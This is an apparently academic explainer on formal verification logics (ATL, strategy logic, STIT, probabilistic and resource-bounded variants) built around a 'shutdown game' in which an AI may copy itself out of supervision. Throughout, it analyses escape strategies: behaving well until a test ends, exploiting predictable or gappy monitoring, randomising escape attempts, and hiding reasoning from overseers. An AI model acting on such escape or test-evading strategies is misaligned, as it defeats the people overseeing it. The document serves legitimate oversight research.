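Policy Q depends on the number of steps so far, which the supervised state doesn't record. The modeler therefore has to split that state into 1,000 states, one for each step. The remaining game has 1,002 states and 3,002 transitions, compared with five transitions under P. But a program can count to 1,000 with ten yes-or-no variables, so the program for Q is hardly longer than the program for P.

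Broersen points out in *CTL.STIT* that users of the ATL checker MOCHA can already fix an agent's behavior by writing its module to act as they assume. But the assumption is then part of the model, and no formula can express "if the AI follows P, then ...".

### Putting the policy in the formula

Strategy logic can do this with its binding operator. In ∀y (AI, x)(overseer, y) G not-free, no quantifier governs x, so the formula's truth depends on which strategy x stands for. At the state supervised, it is true if x is P and false if x is Q.

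A method that needs less computation is to add a single operator to ATL. *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) defines CATL, in which Cᵢ(σ, φ) means "if it were the case that agent i committed to strategy σ, then φ". To evaluate this formula, a checker deletes every transition in which agent i departs from σ and evaluates φ in the remaining model. The deletion takes one pass through the transitions, so checking CATL has the same m × ℓ bound as checking ATL. However, CATL's strategies are memoryless, so Q again needs a model that records the step.

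One agent's commitment can change what the others are able to enforce. In an example from the paper, agents 2 and 3 want to send cargo from London to Paris by rocket. Agent 3 can load the cargo and supply fuel, and agent 2 can fly the rocket. They can't enforce that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 can cancel every attempt to load by trying to unload at the same time. They can enforce it if agent 1 commits to doing nothing.

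The same thing happens in the shutdown game. The overseer can't enforce G supervised, because the AI may copy. But C_AI(P, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G supervised) is true, because the game stays at supervised if the AI always works and the overseer never stops it. If the overseer commits to always looking away, the AI can enforce F free.

Commitments in CATL are irrevocable. An AI committed to P has only one move left in each state, so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩φ means the same as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ, and the trimmed game no longer contains the AI's option to copy. Anyone who wants to know what the AI could do after retraining, or after an attacker takes it over, has to go back to the full game, without the commitment.

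### What an agent is seeing to

In the 1990s, philosophers of action developed "seeing to it that" (STIT) logics, which describe what an agent is bringing about, whereas ATL describes only what it could bring about. The name comes from a way of rephrasing sentences about action, in which "Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod" becomes "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sailed on board the Pequod". Broersen, Herzig and Troquard explain in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* that the theory ignores mental states. A choice selects some possible futures and rules out others, and even a random process can make one. Saying that an AI sees to something therefore doesn't attribute any intention to it.

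In Broersen's logic, [A sstit]Gφ means that the strategies the members of A are now following ensure that φ is always true, whatever the others do. The formula's truth depends on the state, the run and every agent's strategy. The run alone doesn't determine whether the formula is true. If the overseer stops the AI at step 500, P and Q produce the same run, but only P guarantees that the AI never escapes.

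The logic can also express who is responsible for a good outcome:

| AI's policy | Overseer's strategy | Does the AI escape? | Does the AI see to G not-free? | Does the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | always watch | no | yes | yes |
| P | always look away | no | yes | no |
| Q | always watch | no | no | yes |
| Q | always look away | yes | no | no |

In the third row nothing goes wrong, but only because of the overseer.

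ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ becomes ◇[A sstit]Gφ, "it is possible that A sees to it that φ is always true". The translation uses separate operators for the existence of a strategy and for somebody following it, which ATL combines in one operator.

Broersen wants to use this to state assumptions with an ordinary "if ... then", as in "if agent 1 keeps the communication channel running, agents 2 and 3 can reach an agreement". This seems to achieve less than intended, because the logic defines the operator ◇ so that every agent can change its strategy, including agent 1. "Agents 2 and 3 can" therefore still means that they can reach an agreement even if agent 1 closes the channel. CATL captures the intended meaning because it deletes agent 1's other moves before evaluating what the others can do.

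### Assuming goals instead of a policy

All of these methods need the policy itself. An evaluator who doesn't have it may still have an idea of what the agent is trying to achieve, and rational verification starts from that. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022), each agent has a goal written as a temporal formula. It prefers every run that satisfies the goal to every run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. The problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium produces a run with a given property. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool that can also check whether every equilibrium run has the property.

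Researchers restrict attention to equilibria because worst-case analysis is too demanding. According to *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023), a system usually has to work correctly only when the agents around it act in line with their own objectives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that designing for rational opponents is typically less conservative than designing for adversaries.

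Suppose again that the overseer's goal is G not-free and the AI's goal is G not-off. No equilibrium of the shutdown game reaches free, because an overseer whose AI escaped would have done better by always watching. But this result covers only equilibria. If the overseer always looks away and the AI follows policy P, both reach their goals, so their strategies form an equilibrium. The AI would reach its goal just as well with policy Q, but then it would escape. The result doesn't rule this out, because always looking away and policy Q don't form an equilibrium.

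For oversight, it may be more useful to fix one side's strategy and check it against every rational response, a problem that Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies. Suppose the overseer watches for three steps and looks away from then on. Whether this prevents an escape depends on what the AI wants:

| AI's goal | Rational responses | Is free ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| F free | work for three steps, copy at some later one | no |
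| G not-off | anything except copying in the first three steps | no, because some of these responses escape |
| G supervised | always work | yes |

So the evaluator has to know the AI's goal, and good behavior in the past does not reveal it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

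Krakovna and Kramar then consider all the goals that fit an agent's training and ask what share of them would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If the agent can reach n states there that it can revisit forever, at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals would, or at least three quarters when n is 3. The proof assumes that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is a random draw from those that fit, that the agent cares enough about the distant future, and that the new situation leads to no state it saw in training. These are strong assumptions, but the CoinRun problem doesn't depend on them.

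Rational verification also assumes that the agent pursues its goal well and that rational responses exist. Brice gives an example in which a fixed strategy rewards the other player more the later that player moves, provided the move happens eventually. Waiting one step longer would always have been better, so there is no best response, and any claim about "every rational response" is true only because there are no such responses. To fix this, Brice requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, meaning that the most any player could gain by deviating is as small as the game allows.

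*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) assumes less about rationality. Its logic, R-ATL, is about what a coalition can enforce with strategies that aren't dominated. A strategy is dominated if another of the agent's strategies gives the agent a strictly better run whatever the others do, so an agent can avoid dominated strategies without predicting anyone else's choice. In the shutdown game, though, this condition rules out none of the AI's strategies, so P and Q both count as rational whatever the AI wants. If the overseer stops at the first step, all the AI's strategies produce the same run, so none can be strictly better than another against every overseer.

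Rational verification with arbitrary temporal goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, even on a game written out in full. Gutierrez and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete if every agent's goal has the form "if these things happen infinitely often, so do those", like the controller's goal of granting requests. If the property to check also has that form and the number of agents is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

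### Every policy or one policy?

The main argument for checking abilities is that the result covers policies nobody thought of. In CATL, a condition that is true of every run of the full game remains true after any agent commits to any strategy. If a firewall blocks all copying, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not-free is true, and it stays true under P, Q and whatever policy the AI has after its next round of training. The overseer's guarantees also carry over, since always watching prevents an escape under every AI policy.

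The drawback is that the check doesn't take an agent's good behavior into account. Without the firewall, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G not-free is false and the AI fails with P just as it does with Q. Similarly, a coding assistant with permission to delete files would fail a rule that no run may contain a wrongful deletion, however careful it is, because it can delete the wrong files. To pass, it would have to lose a permission it needs for its work. Weakening the rule to ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free doesn't help, because then the AI passes with Q as well.

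Checking the policy separates P from Q, but the result applies only to the policy checked, and retraining the AI produces a new one. The tool also needs the policy as a table, a finite-state machine or a program, and language models don't come in such a form. Their outputs are also partly random. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this breaks the classical assumption that a system either satisfies a property or doesn't.

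An evaluator can also check more than one policy without checking all of them. Li and colleagues describe an earlier logic, ATL with plausibility, in which a formula can restrict the agents to strategies that the modeler considers plausible. We could use it to express what a test has established. After a 999-step test in which the AI always worked, the plausible policies are those that work for the first 999 steps, including both P and Q. If the AI could be following any of these policies, the overseer can safely look away for 999 steps but has to watch from the 1,000th on.

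One test run is enough here because the AI's strategy depends only on the states so far, and the state is supervised whether the overseer is watching or not. If a real system can detect that it is being tested, its test behavior doesn't narrow down the set in this way.

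## What changes when agents cannot see everything?

In all the checks so far, a strategy could depend on the exact state of the game, but real agents often have to act without knowing it. Suppose a guard secretly sets a lock to one of 100 possible codes, and an agent types one code at each step. The right code opens the lock, and a wrong one changes nothing. The model has 100 locked states, locked-1 to locked-100, and one open state.

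In ordinary ATL, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F open is true at every locked state because the agent has a strategy of typing 1 at locked-1, 2 at locked-2 and so on, which opens every lock on the first try. But an agent who doesn't know the code can't follow this strategy.

To exclude it, modelers add to the game a list, for each agent, of the states that agent can't tell apart. The agent must have the same moves available in any two such states, since otherwise it could use the difference to distinguish them. A memoryless strategy is uniform if it gives the same move in any two states the agent can't tell apart. A strategy that uses the history is uniform if it gives the same move after any two histories of the same length whose states look the same to the agent at every step.

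Our agent sees only whether the lock is open. With a uniform memoryless strategy, it therefore types the same code forever and fails on 99 of the 100 locks. With perfect recall, the agent can count its failed tries, so a uniform strategy is a list of codes to try in order. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on opens any lock within 100 tries. If the lock shuts for good after three errors, only the first three codes on the list matter, and no uniform strategy enforces F open.

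| What the strategy may depend on | Locks the best strategy opens | The same, if the lock shuts after three errors |
|---|---|---|
| the exact state | 100 | 100 |
| the present observation | 1 | 1 |
| all observations so far | 100 | 3 |

The example extends one by Pierre-Yves Schobbens, which Jamroga retells. A robber faces a vault with a one-digit binary code, and a wrong digit sets off the alarm. The robber is physically able to open the vault and lacks only the knowledge of which digit to enter.

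### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing the plan

Knowing how to open the lock requires one plan that works for every code the agent considers possible. Adding a knowledge operator to ATL and requiring that the agent know it can open the lock doesn't capture this. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state it can't tell from the current one. For every possible code there is a plan that opens the lock, so the agent knows that some plan works but doesn't know which.

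Even when a uniform strategy works, the agent may not know that it does. At locked-37, "always type 37" is uniform and will succeed, as an observer who knows the code can see. The agent therefore has the objective ability to open the lock. Subjective ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent can't tell from the present one, and the agent at locked-37 has no such memoryless strategy. Jamroga gives the example of a doctor whose patient has symptoms that fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. Whichever disease it is, the doctor has the objective ability to cure the patient in one step. Subjectively, the doctor can cure the patient only by ordering a blood test first and remembering the result.

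Subjective ability may be too reassuring a measure for an AI behind a lock. An AI at locked-37 has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the lock within the three-error limit, but it could open it at once if somebody leaked the code or if it guessed right. Checking what the AI could force with perfect information covers both cases. This check overstates what the AI can do, so if the AI can't force an outcome with perfect information, it can't do so with less.

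For the overseer, the same assumption can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that in the shutdown game an escaped copy runs on one of 100 servers, and the overseer can stop it remotely by naming the server it is on at that step. With perfect information, the overseer can name the right server at once, so "permanent switch", ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, is true. An overseer who can't see where the copy is has to search. If the copy stays put, naming the servers in turn stops it within 100 steps. If it can change servers at every step, then for every search order there is a run in which the overseer never names the right server. The overseer then can't enforce off, and "permanent switch" is false. A designer who relied on ordinary ATL would wrongly approve the switch. The overseer of a language-model agent has a similar problem if part of the agent's reasoning is hidden.

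### The cost of checking memoryless plans

The loops that check ordinary ATL fail for uniform strategies. In the lock example, the first round would add locked-37 because the agent can type 37 there, and locked-38 because it can type 38 there. Each addition is right on its own, but no uniform memoryless strategy types 37 in the first state and 38 in the second. As Bulling and colleagues explain, choosing a move at one state also fixes the move at every state that looks the same, so a checker can't build the strategy one state at a time.

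The law behind the loops also fails. In ordinary ATL, an agent can enforce F p exactly if p is already true or the agent can bring about, in one step, a state from which it can enforce F p. Suppose our doctor is memoryless and the test result disappears from the screen after one step. The doctor can order the test and, while the result is on the screen, has a plan they know will work, such as "always give the first treatment". So the doctor can reach a state from which they can enforce a cure, but they can't enforce one from the start, because a single memoryless plan that orders the test will order it again as soon as the result disappears.

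A checker can instead guess a whole uniform strategy, delete every transition that departs from it, and use CTL to check that every remaining run has the outcome. The last two steps are fast, but there may be very many strategies to guess from. An agent with 4 moves and 30 distinguishable situations has 4³⁰ memoryless strategies, more than a billion billion. Checking a whole ATL formula is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it can be solved with a polynomial number of NP queries and is among the hardest problems that can be solved this way.

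To see where the hardness comes from, suppose an agent in a game must choose true or false for each variable in a Boolean formula, and wins if its choices make the formula true. A variable can appear several times in the formula, so the agent may have to choose its value in several states. If those states look alike to the agent, a uniform strategy must make the same choice in all of them. Finding a winning strategy then amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula.

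| Logic | Perfect information and recall | Uniform, memoryless | Uniform, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | linear | polynomial for coalitions of one or two, NP-hard for larger ones | as for memoryless |
| ATL | linear | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

ATL* takes less computation to check with uniform memoryless strategies than with perfect information, because the checker only has to guess one move for each state. The entries for Coalition Logic reflect a correction. Bulling and colleagues claimed that checking single steps takes polynomial time for every coalition, but later withdrew the claim in an erratum. Checking a single step can be hard with as few as three agents who see different things.

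These complexity results all assume the game is written out as a full table. If lists of conditions describe the moves instead, checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is Δ₃ᵖ-complete, the same as with perfect information.

### Why no algorithm handles perfect recall

When agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, no algorithm can check every ATL formula in every game. Alur and colleagues announced this in 1997 based on an unpublished argument by Mihalis Yannakakis, and others repeated the claim for years without a proof. Dima and Ţiplea published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can enforce G ok, meaning that ok always holds, exactly if the machine runs forever. Alan Turing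 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether every machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether agents 1 and 2 can enforce G ok in every such game.

The game has a fixed, finite number of states, but the machine's tape can grow without limit, so Dima and Ţiplea store the tape across many possible runs. Agent 3's choices determine which run takes place. At any given step, one possible run represents the first cell of the tape, the next represents the gap to its right, the next represents the second cell, and so on. Together, the runs at that step represent the whole tape, including the position of the machine's reading head.

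Because agents 1 and 2 have limited sight, they have to update the tape correctly. Suppose the head is at cell 5 and the machine's program moves it right.

1. In the run for cell 5, agent 1 must make the move that stands for this step of the program. Any other move leads to an error state, where ok is false.
2. Agent 1 can't tell this run from the run for the gap to the right of cell 5, so it makes the same move there. That leads to a state in which agent 2 must repeat the move.
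3. Agent 2 can't tell the gap from cell 6, so it makes the same move in the run for cell 6, which now holds the head.

When the head moves left, the two agents swap roles. If the machine halts, there is no correct move and the game reaches the error state. Dima and Ţiplea note that the agents can find their moves with fairly simple computations, and conclude that the difficulty comes mainly from the agents' partial views.

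The formula has the same form as a common safety requirement, that two guards together keep a system safe. Two human overseers who watch different screens and can't talk to each other are such a coalition. Their case may still be easy, as the lock was, but no tool can decide every such case.

### Where checking becomes possible again

The proof depends on two partners who each see something the other doesn't. A coalition whose members all see the same things, including any single agent, is easier to check. The checker can track the set of states that the agent considers possible. In the lock game, this set starts with 100 codes and loses one with each new try. There may be exponentially many such sets, but only finitely many.

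We can check a group of AIs, even if they see different things, by treating the group as a single agent that sees everything any member sees. The merged agent can carry out every plan that the members could carry out separately, so if it can't force an escape, neither can they. Merging the overseers this way would be a mistake unless they actually share what they see.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that checking ATL* is also decidable when the agents can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. A monitoring team meets this condition if the supervisor sees both screens and the assistant sees only one. The result also holds if the order is based on what agents have learned so far instead of what they see at each moment, and if the order changes during the game. Their method starts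 with the innermost claim about ability in a formula, decides it at every reachable state, and treats the result as a new basic fact. The complexity is still non-elementary, so decidability doesn't make the method practical.

In 2017, Francesco Belardinelli and colleagues studied another class, in which moves are public, as in a card game where the players hold private cards but bid aloud. Players may start with private information, but they all learn the same things from the play, so nobody's private information can keep growing.

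For formulas in which one strategy stays fixed while others vary, quantifier order also matters. Berthon and colleagues show that ATL* with strategy contexts is decidable if agents whose strategies come later in the formula see at least as much as those whose strategies come earlier. With other co-authors, they obtained a similar result for a version of strategy logic in which a label on each quantifier specifies what the strategy may depend on.

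The worked overseer formula chooses the overseer's strategy first and the AI's second, so it meets the condition if the AI sees everything that the overseer sees. A camera feed that only the overseer sees breaks the condition. The modeler can restore it by assuming that the AI sees the feed too, which is cautious for the demand that no AI strategy reaches free. The assumption makes no difference to the other demand, that some AI strategy stays at supervised forever, because that demand needs only one run, and an agent with perfect recall can produce any run that the overseer's strategy allows by counting steps.

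### What the other agents are allowed to see

When a checker restricts a coalition to uniform strategies, the agents outside the coalition can still use any strategy, including ones that rely on full sight and perfect recall. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, point out that this makes a failed check inconclusive. If a group of self-driving cars can reach a goal against all-seeing traffic, it can also reach it against ordinary traffic, but failing against all-seeing traffic doesn't show that it would fail against ordinary traffic.

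The claim "The AI can't force an escape" comes from a failed check, so this warning applies to it. In the earlier game, the overseer can guard only one of two doors at a time. The AI can't enforce F free because each of its plans fails against some way of guarding. But if the overseer ignores the past and so guards the same door every time, the AI can try one door, then the other, and be out by the second step.

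Zhang and colleagues suggest writing each agent's sight and memory into the model, so that its limits apply whether it is inside or outside the coalition. They show that if no agent combines partial sight with perfect recall, checking ATL takes polynomial space and checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. The two-door game, with a full-sighted AI and a memoryless overseer, meets the condition on sight and recall.

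Without changing the model, a designer can check "the overseer can prevent an escape" and restrict only the overseer to uniform strategies. The AI is now outside the coalition, so the check lets it act as if it saw and remembered everything. If the property holds, the overseer can prevent an escape despite its limited view.

Nested ability operators can also lose track of what an agent has seen. Suppose a lock shows its code for one step, then goes dark, and shuts for good after three errors. While the code is visible, an agent with perfect recall can enforce F open by remembering it. We would expect the agent to keep this ability at the next step, but under the standard definition it doesn't, because each nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ starts again from the present state and discards the agent's earlier observations. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, propose evaluating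 formulas on whole histories instead. They prove that the two definitions agree if agents see everything, and also for objective ability. The definitions differ for subjective ability.

This matters for ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off, which means that the overseer can keep the AI from ever gaining the power to avoid shutdown. Suppose the AI needs a password to avoid shutdown and read it an hour ago. Under the standard definition with imperfect information, the inner ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off could be evaluated as if the AI had forgotten the password, so the check could wrongly pass. Evaluating formulas on histories removes the problem but makes the decidable cases harder to check. Modeling the AI as having perfect information also avoids the problem.

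### Plans that a person can carry out

An overseer may see enough and still be unable to follow the strategy that a checker finds, because a strategy can prescribe a different move for each of a million histories, too many for anyone to learn. In 2019 Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano therefore proposed natural strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition is true, make this move". The agent uses the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule applies when no other does. A natural strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵏφ means that coalition A can enforce φ with a natural strategy of complexity at most k.

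In the original shutdown game, the overseer can enforce G not-free with two rules:

1. If the state is supervised, watch.
2. Otherwise, wait.

The conditions are "supervised" and "true", so the complexity is 2. If the conditions mention only facts the overseer can see, this kind of plan is also uniform, because situations that look the same to the overseer trigger the same rule.

Plans may also use memory. Their conditions are then regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a whole history. Trying the 100 codes in turn takes about 100 such rules. The condition of the nth rule is "locked" n times in a row, so the conditions add up to about 5,000 symbols. A person would say "try each code in turn", but the rules cannot compute the next code from the last one. The measure therefore overstates the difficulty here, and a modeler has to choose moves and conditions that match how people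 describe their tasks.

The size limit makes sense only for the people. If we also limited the AI to short plans, we might conclude that it can't escape when a longer plan would let it. The useful requirement is that the overseer has a short plan that works against every behavior of the AI.

In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) extend natural strategies with costs for moves and with conditions that can be partly true. Checking memoryless plans takes polynomial time when the limits on plan complexity and cost are fixed. If the limits are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for a formula with one ability and Δ₂ᵖ-complete in general. Checking plans with memory takes at most polynomial space. Even with fixed limits, the polynomial can be large, because in the worst case its exponent is about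 k², reflecting the number of candidate plans.

They also built a checker, which is part of the open-source tool VITAMIN. For each possible plan, it deletes the transitions that depart from the plan and checks what is left of the game. If any plans work, it returns the least complex one that works, which could serve as instructions for a human overseer. In the case study, a drone carrying a valuable object has to reach a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it, and two rules about the pursuer's distance are enough. In nearly 1,000 trials, the checker agreed with an existing one for a related logic.

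Aruta and colleagues report that running time grows with the number of agents and the complexity limit. For plans with memory, they explored runs only five steps deep to keep the time down. The depth their theorem gives as sufficient is much greater, at least 768 steps even for a three-state game and plans of complexity 2. A positive result from the checker for a plan with memory therefore doesn't yet guarantee that the plan stays safe over longer runs.

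## What if an outcome is only likely, or costs resources?

In the earlier game with two doors, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free and ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-free were both false, because ATL considers only fixed plans. In the state supervised, the AI either works or tries to copy itself out through door A or door B, while the overseer watches one door. Copying through the watched door leads to the state off, so the AI gets only one try.

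| AI's move | Overseer watches A | Overseer watches B |
|---|---|---|
| work | supervised | supervised |
| copy through A | off | free |
| copy through B | free | off |

Now suppose the AI and the overseer can both choose at random. An AI that tosses a fair coin between the doors reaches free with probability 1/2 whatever the overseer does. It can't do better, because an overseer who tosses a coin at every step catches half of all copies, whichever door the AI picks and however long it waits. With three doors and one watcher the probability rises to 2/3, and with ten doors to 9/10. The ATL formulas have the same truth values in all these games, so an AI that cannot enforce an escape may still have a very high chance of escaping.

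If a caught copy returns to the supervised state instead of the off state, the AI can keep trying. If it chooses by coin toss each time, it fails ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, and with unlimited tries it escapes with probability 1. ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free is still false, because on one possible run the overseer guesses right every time.

The overseer's 1/2 also depends on keeping its choice of door unpredictable. If it watches door A 60% of the time, 60% of the copies sent through door B succeed. An overseer whose schedule the AI knows catches nothing.

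### Probabilities in the formula

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) adds a probability threshold to the ability operator. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥p[φ] means that coalition A has a strategy that makes φ happen with probability at least p, whatever the others do. The logic rPATL also has rewards, which are numbers attached to states or moves. For example, if the reward is units of computing power, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩R≥100[C≤10] means that the AI can collect at least 100 units on average over the next ten steps.

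These formulas describe concurrent stochastic games. These games are like concurrent game structures, except that the players' combined moves determine a probability for each next state, and a strategy may assign probabilities to moves. So a modeler no longer has to assume that an overseer watching a door always catches a copy there. If the overseer stops only nine in ten copies at a watched door, the AI's chance of success in the two-door game rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

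In the two-door game, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩P≥0.5[F free] is true and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩P≥0.51[F free] is false. A user can also ask for the highest probability the AI can guarantee by writing ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩Pmax=?[F free]. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* that the highest probability one side can guarantee in these games always equals the lowest to which the other side can hold it. In ATL, one side may be unable to guarantee an outcome that the other side is also unable to prevent, as in the two-door game.

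The checker treats a coalition as one player, so its members can coordinate their random choices. For example, two overseers watching three doors can limit the AI to a 1/3 chance of finding an unwatched door if they jointly pick two different doors at random. If each picks a door at random without consulting the other, the AI's chance is 4/9.

### How a checker finds the number

A single step of the game is a table of numbers, and the AI chooses move probabilities that maximize its worst-case expected result. In the two-door game, if the AI copies through A with probability a and through B with probability b, it escapes with probability b when the overseer watches A and a when the overseer watches B. The smaller of these probabilities is largest when both are 1/2. In general, finding the best probabilities is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

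For longer play, model checkers use value iteration. They start with 1 at the target states and 0 everywhere else. In each round they solve one such table at every state, using the previous round's numbers as the values of the next states. After k rounds, each state's number is the best chance of reaching the target within k steps. In the two-door game, the state supervised gets 1/2 in the first round and keeps that value in later rounds.

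It can be hard to know when to stop value iteration. Suppose the overseer can make only one surprise inspection. If the AI copies during the inspection, it goes to off, and if it copies at any other time, it goes to free. If it is working during the inspection, we count it as free at once, since nobody will look again. If the AI works and the overseer waits, the game continues. Value iteration gives 1/2 after one round, 2/3 after two, and n/(n+1) after n. The true value is 1, because an AI that copies with probability 1/1,000 at each step is caught with probability at most 1/1,000, and it can make that risk as small as it likes.

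A checker usually stops when two successive rounds differ by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a million, it stops after about 1,000 rounds at 0.999, which is wrong by a thousand times the tolerance. Tools can avoid this particular error by first examining the graph to find states whose value is exactly 0 or 1. But if every copy has a 10% chance of failing on its own, this doesn't help, and the numbers slowly approach 0.9 in the same way.

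Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that the usual stopping test doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) provides the first sound test for these games, using a second sequence of estimates that approaches the true value from above. Starting this sequence at 1 isn't enough on its own. In the two-door game, the estimate for supervised would stay at 1 forever, because working leads back to a state whose estimate is 1, and the AI would appear to succeed without ever trying. The paper leaves implementation in PRISM-games, the main tool for such games, to future work.

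### What PRISM-games has checked

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Version 3.0, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues built, handles games with simultaneous moves. These are the largest versions of five of their case studies, with the time for checking one formula after the tool has built the model:

| Case study | Players | States | Transitions | Formula about | Time |
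|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots crossing a grid | 2 | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | probability | 4 minutes |
| Investors in a futures market | 3 | 1,972,773 | 10,435,876 | expected reward | 53 minutes |
| Users sharing a network service | 7 | 714,849 | 3,465,558 | expected reward | 113 minutes |
| Senders on a shared channel | 3 | 3,334,681 | 17,834,254 | expected reward | 69 minutes |
| Intrusion detection over 200 rounds | 2 | 600 | 3,983 | expected reward | 8 seconds |

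The formula for the robots expresses the highest probability of reaching its goal within 24 steps without a crash that one robot can guarantee, whatever the other does.

The network model has about a fifth as many states as the shared channel but takes longer to check, because the checker spends most of its time solving the tables of moves. On the channel, the coalitions have only one option in most states, while in the network model one side can have up to 16. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that the tool builds the whole game before checking it, so state explosion affects it directly. The games also assume that all players see the exact state.

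Kwiatkowska and colleagues added formulas about equilibria between two coalitions whose players may choose at random. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium under the fixed plans of strategy logic, but it has one with random choices, in which each player has probability 1/2 of winning the first round that isn't a draw. Finding equilibria takes much more computation, though. In one test on single-step games with 12 moves per player, the tool found 523,251 equilibria and took about 1 hour and 46 minutes.

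### One random strategy for two demands

PATL and rPATL have the same limitation as ATL when two demands must hold under one overseer strategy. Probabilistic versions of strategy logic can express this. For the original shutdown game, we might require:

```
∃x ( ∀y (overseer, x)(AI, y) P(F free) ≤ 0.01
     ∧ ∃z (overseer, x)(AI, z) P(G supervised) = 1 )
```

"Always watch" still meets both demands. So does an overseer who looks away at each step with probability 1/100. The AI gets one escape attempt, which has a 1% chance of success at any step, and an AI that always works stays supervised forever. An overseer who looks away at exactly every hundredth step fails, since the AI can wait for that step. Random gaps in monitoring may therefore be acceptable where equally frequent regular gaps are not. The 1% risk applies to each AI, though, so if 100 such games run independently and every AI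 tries to escape, at least one succeeds with probability 63%.

No tool can check all such formulas. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, report that model checking strategy logic with probabilities is "highly undecidable" unless strategies are memoryless. Memoryless strategies are easier because each consists of finitely many probabilities, one for every move at every state. Model checking then reduces to a question about finitely many real numbers, which an algorithm can settle, at least in principle. A strategy with memory can use different probabilities after each of infinitely many histories.

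For the formula above, ignoring the AI's memory doesn't change the result, because once the overseer follows a fixed memoryless strategy, remembering the past can't improve the AI's best chance of reaching free. The result can change if we ignore the overseer's memory, since a memoryless overseer can't, for example, increase monitoring after a suspicious event unless the state records that event.

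### Abilities with a budget

An agent may also have a winning strategy that needs more resources than it has. Resource-bounded versions of ATL, which Natasha Alechina and colleagues developed from 2009, specify the resources each move uses and add a budget to the ability operator, so that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤ᵇφ means "A can enforce φ with budget b".

Suppose the lock has 100 possible codes and each try uses one unit of a resource. An agent that remembers its tries can enforce F open with a budget of 100 but not with 99. If it tries the codes in random order, it opens the lock with probability b/100 on a budget of b. With 99 units it therefore succeeds with probability 0.99, even though it cannot enforce F open.

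An agent with a larger budget can still do everything it could do with a smaller one, so the set of goals it can enforce never shrinks as its resources grow. Adding budgets to the earlier definition of power therefore lets an evaluator look for the smallest budget with which the AI can enforce an escape and compare it with the AI's actual budget.

The logic of Aruta and colleagues gives each agent a budget that it cannot refill, so it restricts spending but doesn't describe how an AI gathers resources. To model gathering, a modeler can put the AI's holdings into the state. If the AI can hold from 0 to 100 units, the three-state shutdown game grows to 303 states, and plain ATL can express the claim that the AI can ensure it reaches 100 units. Each further kind of resource multiplies the number of states again.

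A fixed budget also limits the overseer. Suppose watching costs one unit and the overseer's other moves cost nothing. An overseer with 100 units can still enforce G not-free, but only by stopping the AI by the 101st step. After 100 steps of watching, the budget is gone and the only alternative to stopping is looking away.

### Guaranteed long-run averages

For an agent that gathers resources, a steady income may matter more than a budget. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) attaches weights to states and lets a formula require a minimum average weight per step over the infinite run. The coalition needs one strategy that guarantees both the average and a temporal goal, whatever the other agents do.

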